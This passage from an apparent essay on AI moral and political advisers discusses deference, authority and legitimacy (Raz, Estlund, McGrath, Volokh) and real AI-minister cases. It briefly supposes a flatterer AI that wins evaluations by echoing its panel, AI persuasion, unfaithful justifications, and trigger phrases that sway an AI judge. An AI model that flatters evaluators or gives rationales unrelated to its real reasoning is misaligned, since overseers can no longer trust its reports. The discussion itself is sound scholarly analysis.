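The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021). Drawing on the work of Raimond Gaita, he argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. When a recovering alcoholic tells a friend to stop drinking, the speaker's experience gives the words a weight they wouldn't have in a leaflet. A machine has no life of this sort, so it can't give its words that weight.

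One reply is that we often care whether people stand behind their words because it is evidence of sincerity and serious thought. Users of an idealised adviser don't need that evidence, because they already know its answers are correct. We can also learn from a speaker who isn't sincere. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. The joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that she has made a mistake. It doesn't matter that he was joking once she can see the error for herself.

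Howell imagines a brain scanner that reveals what a moral expert believes without anyone having to speak. Adopting the expert's belief this way would seem just as odd as adopting it on the expert's word, which suggests that the speaker may not be the problem. If so, we should look at the person who receives the advice. She can take responsibility for a decision even if her adviser can't. A daughter who moves her father into a care home on the adviser's recommendation can explain the decision to him, visit him, and accept his anger. If she only tells him that the app recommended it, she has let him down, even though the decision was right.

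Sparrow's objection therefore doesn't show that the judge was wrong to defer to the adviser, but it does show why she must still face the burglar and answer for his eighteen-month sentence herself. The objection is stronger against handing the decision over entirely, because then there may be nobody left to answer for the sentence.

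## Whether correct advice gives a right to govern

Suppose a government consults the idealised adviser, which says the pension age should rise from 65 to 67. A 64-year-old bricklayer had planned to retire next spring. He never consulted the adviser, but if its advice becomes law, the state will withhold his pension for two more years whether he agrees or not.

People can ignore what the adviser says about their own lives, but laws bind even those who disagree with them. A good law is therefore not enough for political philosophers, who also ask what gives anyone the authority to make it and the *legitimacy*, or moral standing, to enforce it. Supporters of the argument for deference think that if a law is known to be correct, that is enough for both.

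### The duty to use the best method

Fiona McEvoy, who writes about technology ethics, made the political case in a 2019 article for the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*. She begins with a duty few people would deny, that those who govern must make the best decisions they can with their abilities and resources. She borrows a principle from the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose book *Against Democracy* (2016) defends *epistocracy*, or government by those who know most.

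According to Brennan's *competence principle*, it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or in bad faith. He draws an analogy with criminal trials. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted the defendant, most of us would think the state had no right to punish him based on their verdict. Brennan thinks voters who know almost nothing about politics wrong their fellow citizens in a similar way, and that we should presumptively replace incompetent methods of political decision-making with competent ones.

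McEvoy adds that the duty covers methods as well as effort. A minister who works until midnight on a tax reform hasn't done her duty if she refused, without some exceptional reason, to use a provably better way of deciding. So if an AI system proved better than politicians at making political decisions, governments would have a moral obligation to consult it.

McEvoy lists failures of human judgment to show that there is room for improvement. Philip Tetlock tested political experts on their forecasts and found that their confidence rose with expertise but their accuracy didn't. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into small schools after research on 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small. The worst ones tended to be small too, because a few unusual pupils can shift a small school's average a lot. A review of 136 studies comparing experts with formulas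 found that the formulas did better in about half, with little difference in most of the others.

One of her examples, a study of eight Israeli parole judges, is weaker. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests just after a meal, compared with about 35 percent overall, which suggests that hungry judges fall back on refusing. But critics later pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often anyway, tended to come last before a break.

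Most of this evidence is about prediction. A formula might forecast the cost of pensions better than the treasury but not help decide how much of that cost bricklayers should pay. The idealised adviser is right about both questions only because the thought experiment assumes it.

Some people just dislike the idea of machines in government. McEvoy replies that a preference for human judgment is not an argument for it, and quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought it was unethical to use a worse method of prediction because it felt "warmer and cuddlier". She takes the worry about bias more seriously, since a system trained on records of past injustice can repeat it on a large scale. She answers that the duty arises only if engineers manage to build a system that is ethical as well as accurate.

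She also considers the objection that nobody can hold a machine to account. In her view, we hold people accountable to punish them or to prevent the same harm from recurring, and prevention does more good. Machines might be better at prevention, because one error can lead to a correction in every similar system at once. An idealised adviser makes no errors, so on this view accountability would have no purpose. But even if 67 is the right age, the bricklayer may want somebody to explain to him why people with ruined backs must wait as long as accountants, and to listen to his reply. He can reasonably expect this, and McEvoy's account leaves it out.

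McEvoy concludes that ministers should consult a suitable AI system, take its suggestions seriously and use them to re-examine their own opinions. She doesn't argue that AI should replace governments, at least at this stage. Until a suitable system exists, she thinks governments may experiment with AI advice but have no duty to use it.

If a minister knows that an AI adviser is always right, she can't reject its advice without knowingly imposing a worse policy on the public. Her duty to make the best decision she can therefore requires her to follow the advice, not just consult the adviser. But she owes that duty to the public, and it doesn't give the adviser a right to govern anyone. If parliament passes a new pension age on the adviser's recommendation, a bricklayer has to accept it because parliament passed it, just as he would if the idea had come from a professor.

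McEvoy also claims more than Brennan's principle supports. Competence is normally a minimum standard. A surgeon who succeeds in 98 operations out of 100 doesn't become incompetent when a robot starts succeeding in all 100, though her patients may have good reason to prefer the robot. Similarly, the principle might rule out a reckless parliament without ruling out a reasonably good one. The claim that officials must use the *best* available method has to rest on their duty to the public, and that duty concerns how officials should decide without settling who should hold office.

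### Raz's test for authority

Joseph Raz's account of authority seems to support rule by a perfect adviser. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they follow its directives than if they try to follow those reasons directly. He called this the *normal justification thesis*.

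For example, a café owner already has a strong reason not to poison her customers. She will make fewer of them ill if she follows the food inspector's rules about storing chicken than if she relies on her sense of smell. On Raz's view, this justifies the inspector's authority over her kitchen, because the inspector helps her act on reasons she already has rather than giving her new aims.

On this account, a government can have authority over some people and not others. It may have authority over most of us about the safety of drugs, but not over an expert pharmacologist who would do no better by following its rules than by using her own knowledge. If the adviser is perfect, these exceptions seem to disappear, because not even the pharmacologist knows more about drugs than it does. Premise 2 also supports the argument, because Raz thought that people must have sufficient reason to believe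 that an authority passes the test, and everybody who knows the adviser is perfect has such a reason.

A perfect adviser therefore seems to pass the test more easily than any actual government. But the test compares obeying an authority with deciding unaided, and people with access to perfect advice don't have to decide unaided. Once a taxpayer learns from the adviser that her fair share is £4,000, she knows what to pay, and an order to pay it would give her no new information.

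Authority makes more of a difference when people know what they should do but don't do it, or when many people have to act together, and in those cases being right isn't enough. Raz held that a political authority needs actual power over people's behaviour, because it can't coordinate people who ignore it. On his account, an adviser that knows the best site for a reservoir has no political authority if no builder or police officer acts on its instructions.

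Raz's article *The Problem of Authority* (2006) states another requirement, the *independence condition*. An authority is justified only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Suppose the adviser correctly tells Anna that she would be happier married to Ben than to Carl. She may be wise to listen, but the adviser has no authority to order her to marry Ben, because making her own choice matters more than making the best one.

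It isn't obvious how much of politics this exempts. Anna decides whom she marries, but a single voter among 30 million almost never decides the pension age, and a voter on the losing side has to live under a law she opposed. Defenders of democracy usually answer that citizens decide *together*, and that a people can have the same interest in running its own affairs as Anna has in running hers. That is plausible when a country chooses its official language or what to commemorate on public holidays, but much less so when it chooses how much chlorine to put in the water. The pension age is in between, since it depends partly on life expectancy and public debt and partly on what citizens think about work and old age.

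So even an adviser that never errs may have no authority over some political questions. If people asked it one of these questions, it would presumably tell them to decide for themselves, and following that advice would mean not letting it rule.

### Being right and being the boss

Stephen Darwall objected to Raz that people can do better by following someone who has no right to give them orders. A good financial planner could get most of us to save more sensibly for retirement. If you ignore her plan, you are being foolish, but you haven't disobeyed her, and she has no standing to demand that you comply.

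In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund makes a similar objection to rule by experts, or epistocracy. He splits the case for it into three claims: that political questions have true answers, that some people know these answers better than others, and that their knowledge justifies giving them power. Estlund is willing to accept the first two claims but not the third. Even if someone is right about pensions, other people can still ask what makes that person the boss. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the *expert/boss fallacy*.

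The thought experiment assumes that there are correct answers and that the adviser has them, so Estlund's objection applies in full. Making the adviser more reliable doesn't answer the objection, because Estlund has already granted that the adviser is right.

Estlund also holds that nobody may rule others by force without a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. He doesn't fully specify which views are qualified, but he means to exclude the crazy and the vicious and include many that are reasonable but mistaken. A devout Catholic and a secular socialist may both hold qualified views about abortion, though they can't both be right. Rule by human experts fails this requirement because qualified people disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave extra votes to graduates, for example, a reasonable person could object that graduates might share undetected biases.

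A proof that the adviser is perfect might not meet the requirement if only specialists can follow it. The bricklayer would then have to learn that the adviser is perfect from a committee of computer scientists and philosophers. Before accepting the adviser's rule, he would have to accept that the committee can recognise perfect political judgment, and qualified people could dispute that just as they dispute extra votes for graduates.

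The thought experiment makes a much stronger assumption, that *everybody* knows the adviser is right. In that case the Catholic and the socialist both know that its answer about abortion is correct, and at least one of them has to give up a deep conviction. No qualified person could reject its rule on the ground that it might be mistaken or biased. So the assumption removes the usual reason for rejecting experts, but only in a world where people who have consulted the adviser no longer disagree about justice.

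Even there, the bricklayer might accept that 67 is the correct age and still object that the people who have to live under a law should make it. Whether this is a qualified objection depends on whether self-government matters apart from its results.

Supporters of the argument can also object to Estlund's requirement itself, since it gives every qualified point of view something like a veto. Suppose the adviser's health policy would save 2,000 lives a year, voters would not adopt it themselves, and one group of reasonable people can't accept being ruled by a machine. The requirement then forbids imposing the policy, and the 2,000 people it would have saved each year die. Brennan replies instead that the competence principle only denies power to the incompetent, without giving it to the wise. This defends his principle well but doesn't help the adviser, because showing that parliament has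 no right to rule doesn't show that the adviser has one.

Estlund thinks authority can sometimes bind people who haven't consented to it. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and gives a passenger orders. The passenger has a duty to obey even if he refuses to consent, because refusing would be wrong. A supporter of deferring to a perfect adviser could argue that refusing its authority is just as wrong. This seems right in some emergencies, such as an epidemic that is spreading faster than parliament can meet. The argument is less convincing as a basis for permanent government, because the attendant's authority ends once the survivors are safe.

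### Equal standing

The bricklayer's objection depends on an account of why self-government matters. Lechterman worries that leading theories of democracy may not provide a good enough one. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want but decides for itself which of their preferences should count.

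Some philosophers, known as *instrumentalists*, think democracy is justified because it tends to produce better results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for human rights, than other systems do. They can resist the algocrat for now by pointing out that AI systems are biased and that people can hack or manipulate them. But the thought experiment assumes these problems are solved, and Lechterman argues that if they were, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing political decisions over to AI as a moral obligation.

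Other philosophers value democracy because it treats citizens as equals. A monarchy or an oligarchy gives some people more power, which implies that they are wiser or that their interests matter more. This would be a strong objection to giving graduates extra votes even if they voted perfectly, because a bricklayer would still have a lower official status than his graduate neighbours.

Lechterman doubts that this objection works against the algocrat, which doesn't live among the people it governs. It doesn't expect people to bow to it, and it doesn't collect privileges as a reward for ruling. People would have to admit that it was better than they are at making policy, but this is no more humiliating than admitting that a calculator is better at long division. Citizens might even become more equal in one respect, since rich donors could no longer buy more influence than anyone else.

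This reply is convincing only if nobody has special control over the machine. Somebody has to maintain it and decide which questions it gets, and police officers have to enforce its answers. If a small group could switch it off whenever they disliked its advice, they would have a power that the bricklayer lacks, even if they never used it. A perfect adviser could recommend fair rules about who may do what to it, but it can't make people follow them.

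The last defence of democracy that Lechterman considers is about *alienation*. On this view, having a voice in politics lets people see their society as their own work. Two countries could have identical pension laws, one passed by parliament after years of public argument and the other issued by the algocrat in an afternoon. Bricklayers in both would retire at 67, but only those in the first country could regard the law as something they and their fellow citizens had made.

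Unlike the complaint about rank, this objection applies even if no person controls the machine. Lechterman isn't sure how much weight it has, because many people might accept some alienation if it greatly reduced injustice. The objection also assumes that citizens of real democracies feel like authors of their laws, which many don't. A parliament that debated the adviser's recommendations but always adopted them could preserve part of this sense of authorship without making the laws less correct.

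### What the people judged are owed

Unlike a pension law, which applies to millions of people at once, a decision by a court or a hospital usually concerns one person. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that this person is owed *recognition respect*, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires another moral agent to endorse it as right for that particular person, knowing what it will mean for him, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. On this view, even an accurate AI can't do this, and using the same AI for everyone would treat people equally but give none of them the recognition they are owed.

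Part of Susienka's case depends on how current systems work. They judge a defendant by statistics about similar people, perhaps using his postcode or his parents' behaviour, and Susienka thinks he deserves a judgment about his own case. The idealised adviser is right about each individual defendant, which removes that objection and leaves only the complaint that no person made the decision.

Insisting on a human decision may harm other people, as it might when a manager insists on ruling on employees' complaints herself. If judges worked without the adviser and wrongly convicted 20 of every 1,000 defendants, those 20 would go to prison, and they would probably not feel that the court had shown them respect by having a human judge them face to face.

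One compromise is for a judge to receive the adviser's verdict, study the case, and then announce the decision as her own. Susienka expects this to fail in practice, because people who are supposed to review a machine's output rarely override it. They can become what Karen Yeung calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control. If the adviser is perfect, though, it makes no errors for the judge to take the blame for, and she isn't negligent if she never overrides it. Susienka's argument still rules out a judge who reads out the result without taking responsibility for it.

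Susienka also thinks people harm themselves by handing over serious decisions. A judge who sentences one shoplifter after another may begin to doubt the law she is applying, and citizens who have to answer for their society's punishments have a reason to keep asking whether those punishments are fair. Susienka follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on people having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A perfect adviser would tell citizens when a law was unjust, so injustice wouldn't necessarily last longer, but moral deskilling could leave citizens unable to notice it themselves.

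Pope Leo XIV (2026) also insisted in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech of 30 October, that certain decisions must never be delegated, such as putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, where the person risks becoming a mere piece of data. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the English version quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). He encouraged governments to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

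Some of Leo's reasons apply only to fallible machines. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The idealised adviser is, by definition, reliable. His other reasons would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. Quoting his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he said that AI systems do not know from within what love, friendship or responsibility mean. He also warned that granting them legal personhood could leave people who are harmed confronting a faceless entity.

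None of this forbids asking a perfect machine for advice, or even clearly forbids letting it act, since a decision can be "subject to" oversight if an official is able to stop it. The requirement that oversight be "informed" is stricter. If an official signs a deportation order knowing only that it is correct, because the adviser is always right, it would be odd to call her oversight informed. On a strict reading, Leo's position would require her to learn the reasons for the order before she signs it.

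### Who sets the machine's ends

Capriati (2025), in *Fictional Mechanical Minds*, asks what people would have to believe in order to accept government by a machine because it is more rational than they are. In what Capriati calls the *epistemic conception* of politics, people believe that:

- some decisions are better than others;
- there is a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how the government makes its decisions;
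- the government is able to discover the correct decisions;
- this ability is what justifies the government.

People who hold these beliefs should accept whichever ruler they consider most rational. They will want to count votes if they trust individual citizens to know their own interests, and to deliberate publicly if they trust groups that argue things out. If they trust a machine more than either, they will want *machine-government*, in which a machine makes the decisions of collective interest. Capriati adds that even a government that read coffee grounds could be justified this way, provided people were willing to assume, and demonstrate, that the grounds contained relevant information.

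Capriati mostly uses "legitimacy" to mean that the governed accept their government. Estlund is concerned instead with a government's moral standing, which a coffee-reading government could lack even if people accepted it. In a footnote, Capriati adds that rationality isn't enough to justify giving a machine the power to decide. Other conditions may be needed, such as transparency and a way for users to check the decisions.

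Capriati uses "rational" to mean good at choosing means to an end, which leaves open where the end comes from. The paper imagines three people in a library who disagree about whether to close the window. They could let the person sitting nearest decide, because he knows best whether insects will get in. But whether to close the window depends on what all three want, and sitting near it doesn't make him an expert on that. Similarly, a thermostat can hold a room at exactly 21 degrees, but a person has to choose that temperature.

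Following a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, Capriati notes that the measure of a machine's success is, at least initially, in the mind of its designer or users. The paper then sets aside how objectives are determined, because its argument is about means. But the choice of objective matters a great deal to the bricklayer. A perfectly rational machine might answer 67 if its designers told it to minimise public debt, and 62 if they told it to reduce hardship among manual workers.

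In Capriati's version of machine-government, citizens set the ends. The machine collects, weighs and processes their preferences, and Capriati denies that this would be a dictatorship. The nearest real example in the paper is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system based on large language models. Like a mediator, it gathers the views of a group's members and writes a proposal that they might all accept. The group then votes on the proposal, so the system is closer to an adviser than to a ruler.

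Larger schemes of this kind have also been proposed. Lechterman describes the physicist César Hidalgo's proposal to give every citizen a personal bot, trained on what that citizen tells it, which would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. In Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", the government would work out what people want from their travel, purchases and online activity. Lechterman points out that someone's late-night scrolling may reveal more about their vices than their values, and that some preferences are for dominating other people. Even with accurate data, somebody has to choose a rule for combining it, and the choice of weights is already a political decision, as in Johnson's objection to Moor. A rule that counts everyone's preferences equally could produce a different pension age from one that counts strong preferences more, and neither would count the preferences of taxpayers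 who haven't been born yet.

The idealised adviser avoids this difficulty because it is, by definition, right about ends as well as means. But being right about ends requires Capriati's second condition, a standard of correctness independent of how people decide, and some political questions may not have one. If a country is choosing a new anthem, the best choice may be the one its people would make after hearing the candidates. The adviser could predict that choice perfectly. But if an anthem is right partly because people actually chose it, the adviser can't give a correct answer until they have voted.

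### Advisers and ministers in office

No country has an idealised adviser, but some governments have introduced AI into cabinet-level decision-making. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved launching and using a Cabinet AI Adviser System. According to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, it will use 32 specialised AI assistants to analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. Later that month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an "agentic" AI platform, meaning one that can carry out tasks by itself (The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026)). On 25 November the federal cabinet unveiled FedAI, a platform for government services (The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform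 to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026)).

The cabinet system is formally close to what McEvoy recommended, since it advises and ministers decide. But the duty to consult that she proposes applies only to a system that people have shown to be better than ministers and ethically sound. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said that the goal was "faster and more accurate decisions", which expresses a hope that the system will be reliable but is not evidence that it is. The assistants will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions and their implementation, which is closer to supervising ministers than to advising them.

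The UAE also illustrates Estlund's distinction. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and voters do not elect its cabinet. If the system's advice were perfect, Emirati laws would probably improve, but the people who enact them would have no better claim to authority than before.

Albania went further, at least in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system meant to fight corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Despite the appearance of delegation, the prime minister is still formally in charge, because the decree appointing the government made Rama himself responsible for setting Diella up and running it.

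More than a year later, officials still described the use of AI in procurement as yet to come. In October 2026 Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj as saying that it would start that autumn. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated notice from the government's press office, the Media and Information Agency, gives her target as the autumn of the following year. In mid-November Diella, who still had the title of minister, presented a new centralised procurement model in a video message (24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama also announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in the new system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

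The case for an AI minister was that nobody can bribe it, but people can still influence its decisions through those who write its criteria or choose which bids it sees. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on Diella's first anniversary that the state agency that developed it is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Even if a company that loses a contract has no objection to the software, it will want to know who writes the criteria and chooses the bids, and how to remove them.

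## Judging an adviser when there is no agreed answer key

Measuring an adviser's reliability requires a list of correct answers. Hospitals can compile one for scans, because after a surgeon removes the lump, a pathologist examines it under a microscope and the radiologist learns whether the AI was right. Nobody can compile one for prison sentences like the burglar's eighteen months. Whether or not he reoffends after his release, most people who disagreed about his sentence at the start will still disagree.

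Supporters of premise 2 therefore need to explain how people could find out that the adviser is always correct on questions that have no agreed answers.

### The track-record problem

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has written extensively about this difficulty. She thinks that moral questions have objectively correct answers, and that taking someone's word for them is in principle no worse than taking a physicist's word about physics. She thinks the hard part is finding out whose word to take.

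In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath began with advisers who are easy to check. If a weather app says that it will rain within 30 minutes, you can go outside and see, even if you know no meteorology. You can judge a cobbler by whether his shoes are comfortable and last a long time, whatever his theory of shoemaking. She then compared two eminent philosophers, Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, who will answer some moral questions differently. To find out which of them is right more often, you would have to rely on your own moral judgment, which isn't an independent check.

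The people best able to recognise a good moral adviser are the ones who least need one, while people with poor judgment will prefer advisers who share their mistakes. Suppose a man gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions right and uses his own answers to mark two advisers. He gives the perfect adviser 60 out of 100, because it disagrees with him on the 40 he got wrong. He gives 100 to the adviser that makes exactly the same mistakes he does. Someone with a poor sense of direction can judge his advisers more reliably, because he can check whether their directions got him to the station.

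In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath argued that people's distrust of moral experts is a problem for philosophers who believe in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, as in physics, so it is puzzling that deferring to those people seems odd. A reply, *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, explains the oddness by pointing out that deferring to a peer is suspicious on any subject. A mathematician wouldn't simply take the word of another she considered equally good. If this explanation is right, the suspicion shouldn't apply to the idealised adviser, which is nobody's peer. But people would have to know that it wasn't their peer, which is hard for them to find out.

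McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that ethics differs from other subjects only in degree. If all moral theorists had a breakthrough and came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. Many people also believe that societies do worse when they adopt immoral policies, which would make unrest some evidence of injustice. But it is weak evidence, because ending an injustice can also cause unrest. In 1962, for example, a white crowd rioted when James Meredith became the first Black student to enrol at the University of Mississippi.

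Her most useful suggestion is to track how your own opinions change. Suppose you and a friend have disagreed about 20 moral questions over the years. You eventually came to agree with your friend on 15 of them, and your friend came to agree with you on 2. This gives you a reason to think your friend is probably right about whatever you disagree on now.

Coming to agree with an adviser is weaker evidence of its reliability if the adviser is what changed your mind, because it might show only that the adviser is persuasive. The AI in the Moscow experiment persuaded people to accept answers that went against accepted norms. To rule out persuasion, an AI could write down its answers and seal them for ten years. If people's opinions moved towards the sealed answers much more often than away from them, persuasion by the AI couldn't be the explanation. The test would be slow, and it would still assume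 that people's opinions improve with time, but it would provide better evidence than asking people today whether they agree with the AI.

A quicker test uses historical cases. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time, Bentham on the treatment of animals and Mill on the rights of women. McGrath agreed with her interviewers that such a record would count in favour of utilitarianism, although it would have to be compared with the record of the Kantians and others. Researchers could similarly train a machine only on texts written before 1700 and ask it about slavery. It would be impressive if the machine condemned slavery when most of the writers it learned from accepted it. But we can recognise that the machine was ahead only on questions where people have since come to agree with it. If it also condemned something that nearly everyone accepts now, we wouldn't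 know whether it was right.

Credentials don't help much either. Singer has listed five qualifications for a moral expert: logical reasoning, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet the criteria far better, yet they disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. A language model can summarise the ethical theories and was trained on more facts than any professor has read, but its reliability is still as uncertain as theirs.

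### From easy cases to hard ones

Howell thinks the contrast with other subjects is less sharp than it looks. Someone may be a good judge of some values, use them to establish an adviser's track record, and then defer to the adviser about others. For example, a woman who is very perceptive about honesty but never sure what generosity requires could test an adviser on honesty and then ask it how much to give her cousin. People also agree on some moral questions. Almost nobody thinks it acceptable to torture people for fun.

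We could test the AI on 1,000 moral questions whose answers everybody knows and, if it gets them all right, trust it on the difficult ones.

The procedure is worth carrying out because it would expose many bad advisers. But it couldn't distinguish a machine that is always correct from one that reports whatever most people would say. Both would score 1,000 out of 1,000 on questions that most people get right. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either, and another million easy questions wouldn't change that. The machines would give different answers only on questions that most people get wrong, and we have no answer key for those.

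Mathematicians can avoid this problem because some questions are hard to answer but easy to check. People may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but once a machine proposes them, a schoolchild can check the answer by multiplying. The closest equivalent in ethics is a consideration you would never have thought of but recognise as important once someone mentions it. Suppose our judge reads the adviser's reasons in 50 old burglary cases. In 12 of them, it raises a relevant point she had missed, and each time she agrees after thinking it over for a week. She learns more about the adviser from these cases than from 1,000 questions about torture, because she couldn't have supplied the 12 points herself. However, she has to trust that the adviser hasn't talked her into agreeing.

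Trusting an adviser on one set of values because it has judged well on another is also risky. Thomas Jefferson wrote some of the best-known sentences about liberty, but he owned slaves. A reader who tested him only on freedom of religion would have greatly overestimated his judgment about who was entitled to be free.

Howell also replies that we often learn from testimony who is reliable. Most of us trust scientists because they hold positions at respected institutions or publish in respected journals, and we take other people's word that these are respectable. At the highest levels of science, only the members of a small group can assess one another's work. Outsiders still defer to them, and Howell sees nothing wrong with that.

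He is right that few people check an expert's record themselves. But in much of science, the people who vouch for one another also produce things that outsiders can check. If physicists were badly wrong about relativity, satellite navigation would drift by kilometres a day and drivers would notice. If a committee of philosophers wrongly certified that an AI had excellent moral judgment, outsiders would have no similar way to notice the mistake.

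Howell also points out that we rarely demand proof of reliability before believing someone. We follow directions from strangers, for example. If we could learn nothing from a source until another source had confirmed its reliability, we would need a third source to confirm the second, and so on. This is a good defence of ordinary moral trust, like that of the couple who ask a friend about paying for their wedding. It gives less support to premise 2, because you can reasonably believe a stranger who says that the station is on the left without believing that he has never been wrong about anything.

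### Volokh's blind competition

Lawyers face a similar difficulty, because good judges often disagree about the right decision, yet governments still have to appoint judges. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argues that we should decide whether an AI is good enough to be a judge by assessing the opinions it writes rather than how it produces them.

He calls his method the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A computer competes against, say, ten average performers in some field, and everyone does the same ten tasks. If nobody can score the results objectively, a panel of perhaps ten experts marks them without knowing which competitor is the computer. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the people it would replace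 aren't. A computer proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, who are better than the average trial judge.

For findings of fact, Volokh would use an answer key. The organisers would pick cases in which they know who is lying, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later or because they have withheld some from the competitors, and count how often each competitor finds the truth. For questions of law, he would score competitors on how persuasive they are. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, would read each competitor's opinions and report which it finds convincing.

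Volokh chose persuasion as the test because people have many different ideas of what is fair, wise or correct. A panel member only has to say whether the opinion persuaded her that the result was legally correct, however she understands correctness, so she doesn't have to settle which idea is right. If an AI keeps persuading her that its decisions are correct, Volokh asks how she can sensibly maintain that it is bad at judging.

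The AI uses the same idea to decide. Let M(*r*) be the most persuasive opinion the AI can write for a result *r*, and let P measure how persuasive an opinion is. The AI chooses the result for which P(M(*r*)) is highest. If its best opinion scores 70 for a twelve-month sentence, 82 for eighteen months and 65 for two years, the burglar gets eighteen months.

Volokh would introduce such systems gradually, starting with having them draft opinions for human judges to review. If the judges rarely needed to change the drafts, and the AI passed the blind test, a court could let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work after making her a partner. Volokh thinks this would probably require constitutional amendments in the United States. That concession is sensible, because doing well in a competition shows competence but doesn't answer Estlund's question about what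 makes the winner the boss.

He suggests trying the idea in private arbitration, where both sides can agree to it in advance. This has begun to happen. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitration service early in 2026. A human reviews and validates the output, but the association's chief technology officer said the whole concept was "to let the AI lead".

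### What the competition measures

Volokh's test could show that an AI writes legal opinions that experts find at least as convincing as those of the average human judge. That would be impressive, and might be reason enough to let the AI settle disputes over parking fines, but it would fall far short of showing that the AI is always correct.

One difficulty is that the panel can be wrong. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), seven of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. On a panel, those seven would presumably have found an AI persuasive when it agreed with them. Volokh accepts that evaluators have biases and fall for fallacies, but replies that this is just as true when people choose human judges. That reply is enough for his question, which is whether to replace fallible judges with machines, but it doesn't help someone who wants to identify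 a perfect adviser.

A perfect adviser might even score lower on the test than a flatterer. Suppose the panel starts with the right view in 90 of 100 cases and the wrong view in 10. The perfect adviser argues for the right result every time. It persuades the panel in those 90 cases and in 4 of the other 10, so it scores 94. A second AI, the flatterer, has learned to predict what the panel already thinks and argues for that. It scores 100, although it is wrong in 10 cases.

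A persuasive opinion doesn't necessarily show why the AI reached its decision. Volokh wants the AI to give reasons that support the result, but he doesn't require them to be a true account of how it got there. He thinks human judges are often in the same position because they can't really tell why they believed one witness and not another. The justifications that Moor relied on under fuzzy standards are weaker evidence if the AI could have written equally good ones for the opposite result. A panel could check this by having half its members read the AI's best opinion for one side and half read its best opinion for the other. If both halves were convinced, the test would have measured the AI's skill as an advocate.

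Volokh worries most about security. Hackers could alter the program, or litigants might discover a glitch, such as a phrase that makes the AI rule in their favour because it happened to appear in the briefs of past winners. People can also bribe human judges or play on their prejudices, but each judge decides only her own cases, while one program might decide a large share of the country's cases. Publishing the program would help outsiders find its faults, but it would also let a rich litigant run thousands of versions of an argument through it and submit whichever worked best. A panel that read ten ordinary opinions would be unlikely to notice such a weakness.

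### AI judges and skilled advocates

Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, have since run an experiment measuring how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), they write that a judge must be open to persuasion, because otherwise hearing the parties would be pointless, but shouldn't just side with the better advocate.

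The researchers took 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments between them, covering both sides of every case. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument from each side to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with more or less time to reason. They ran 24,000 trials in total.

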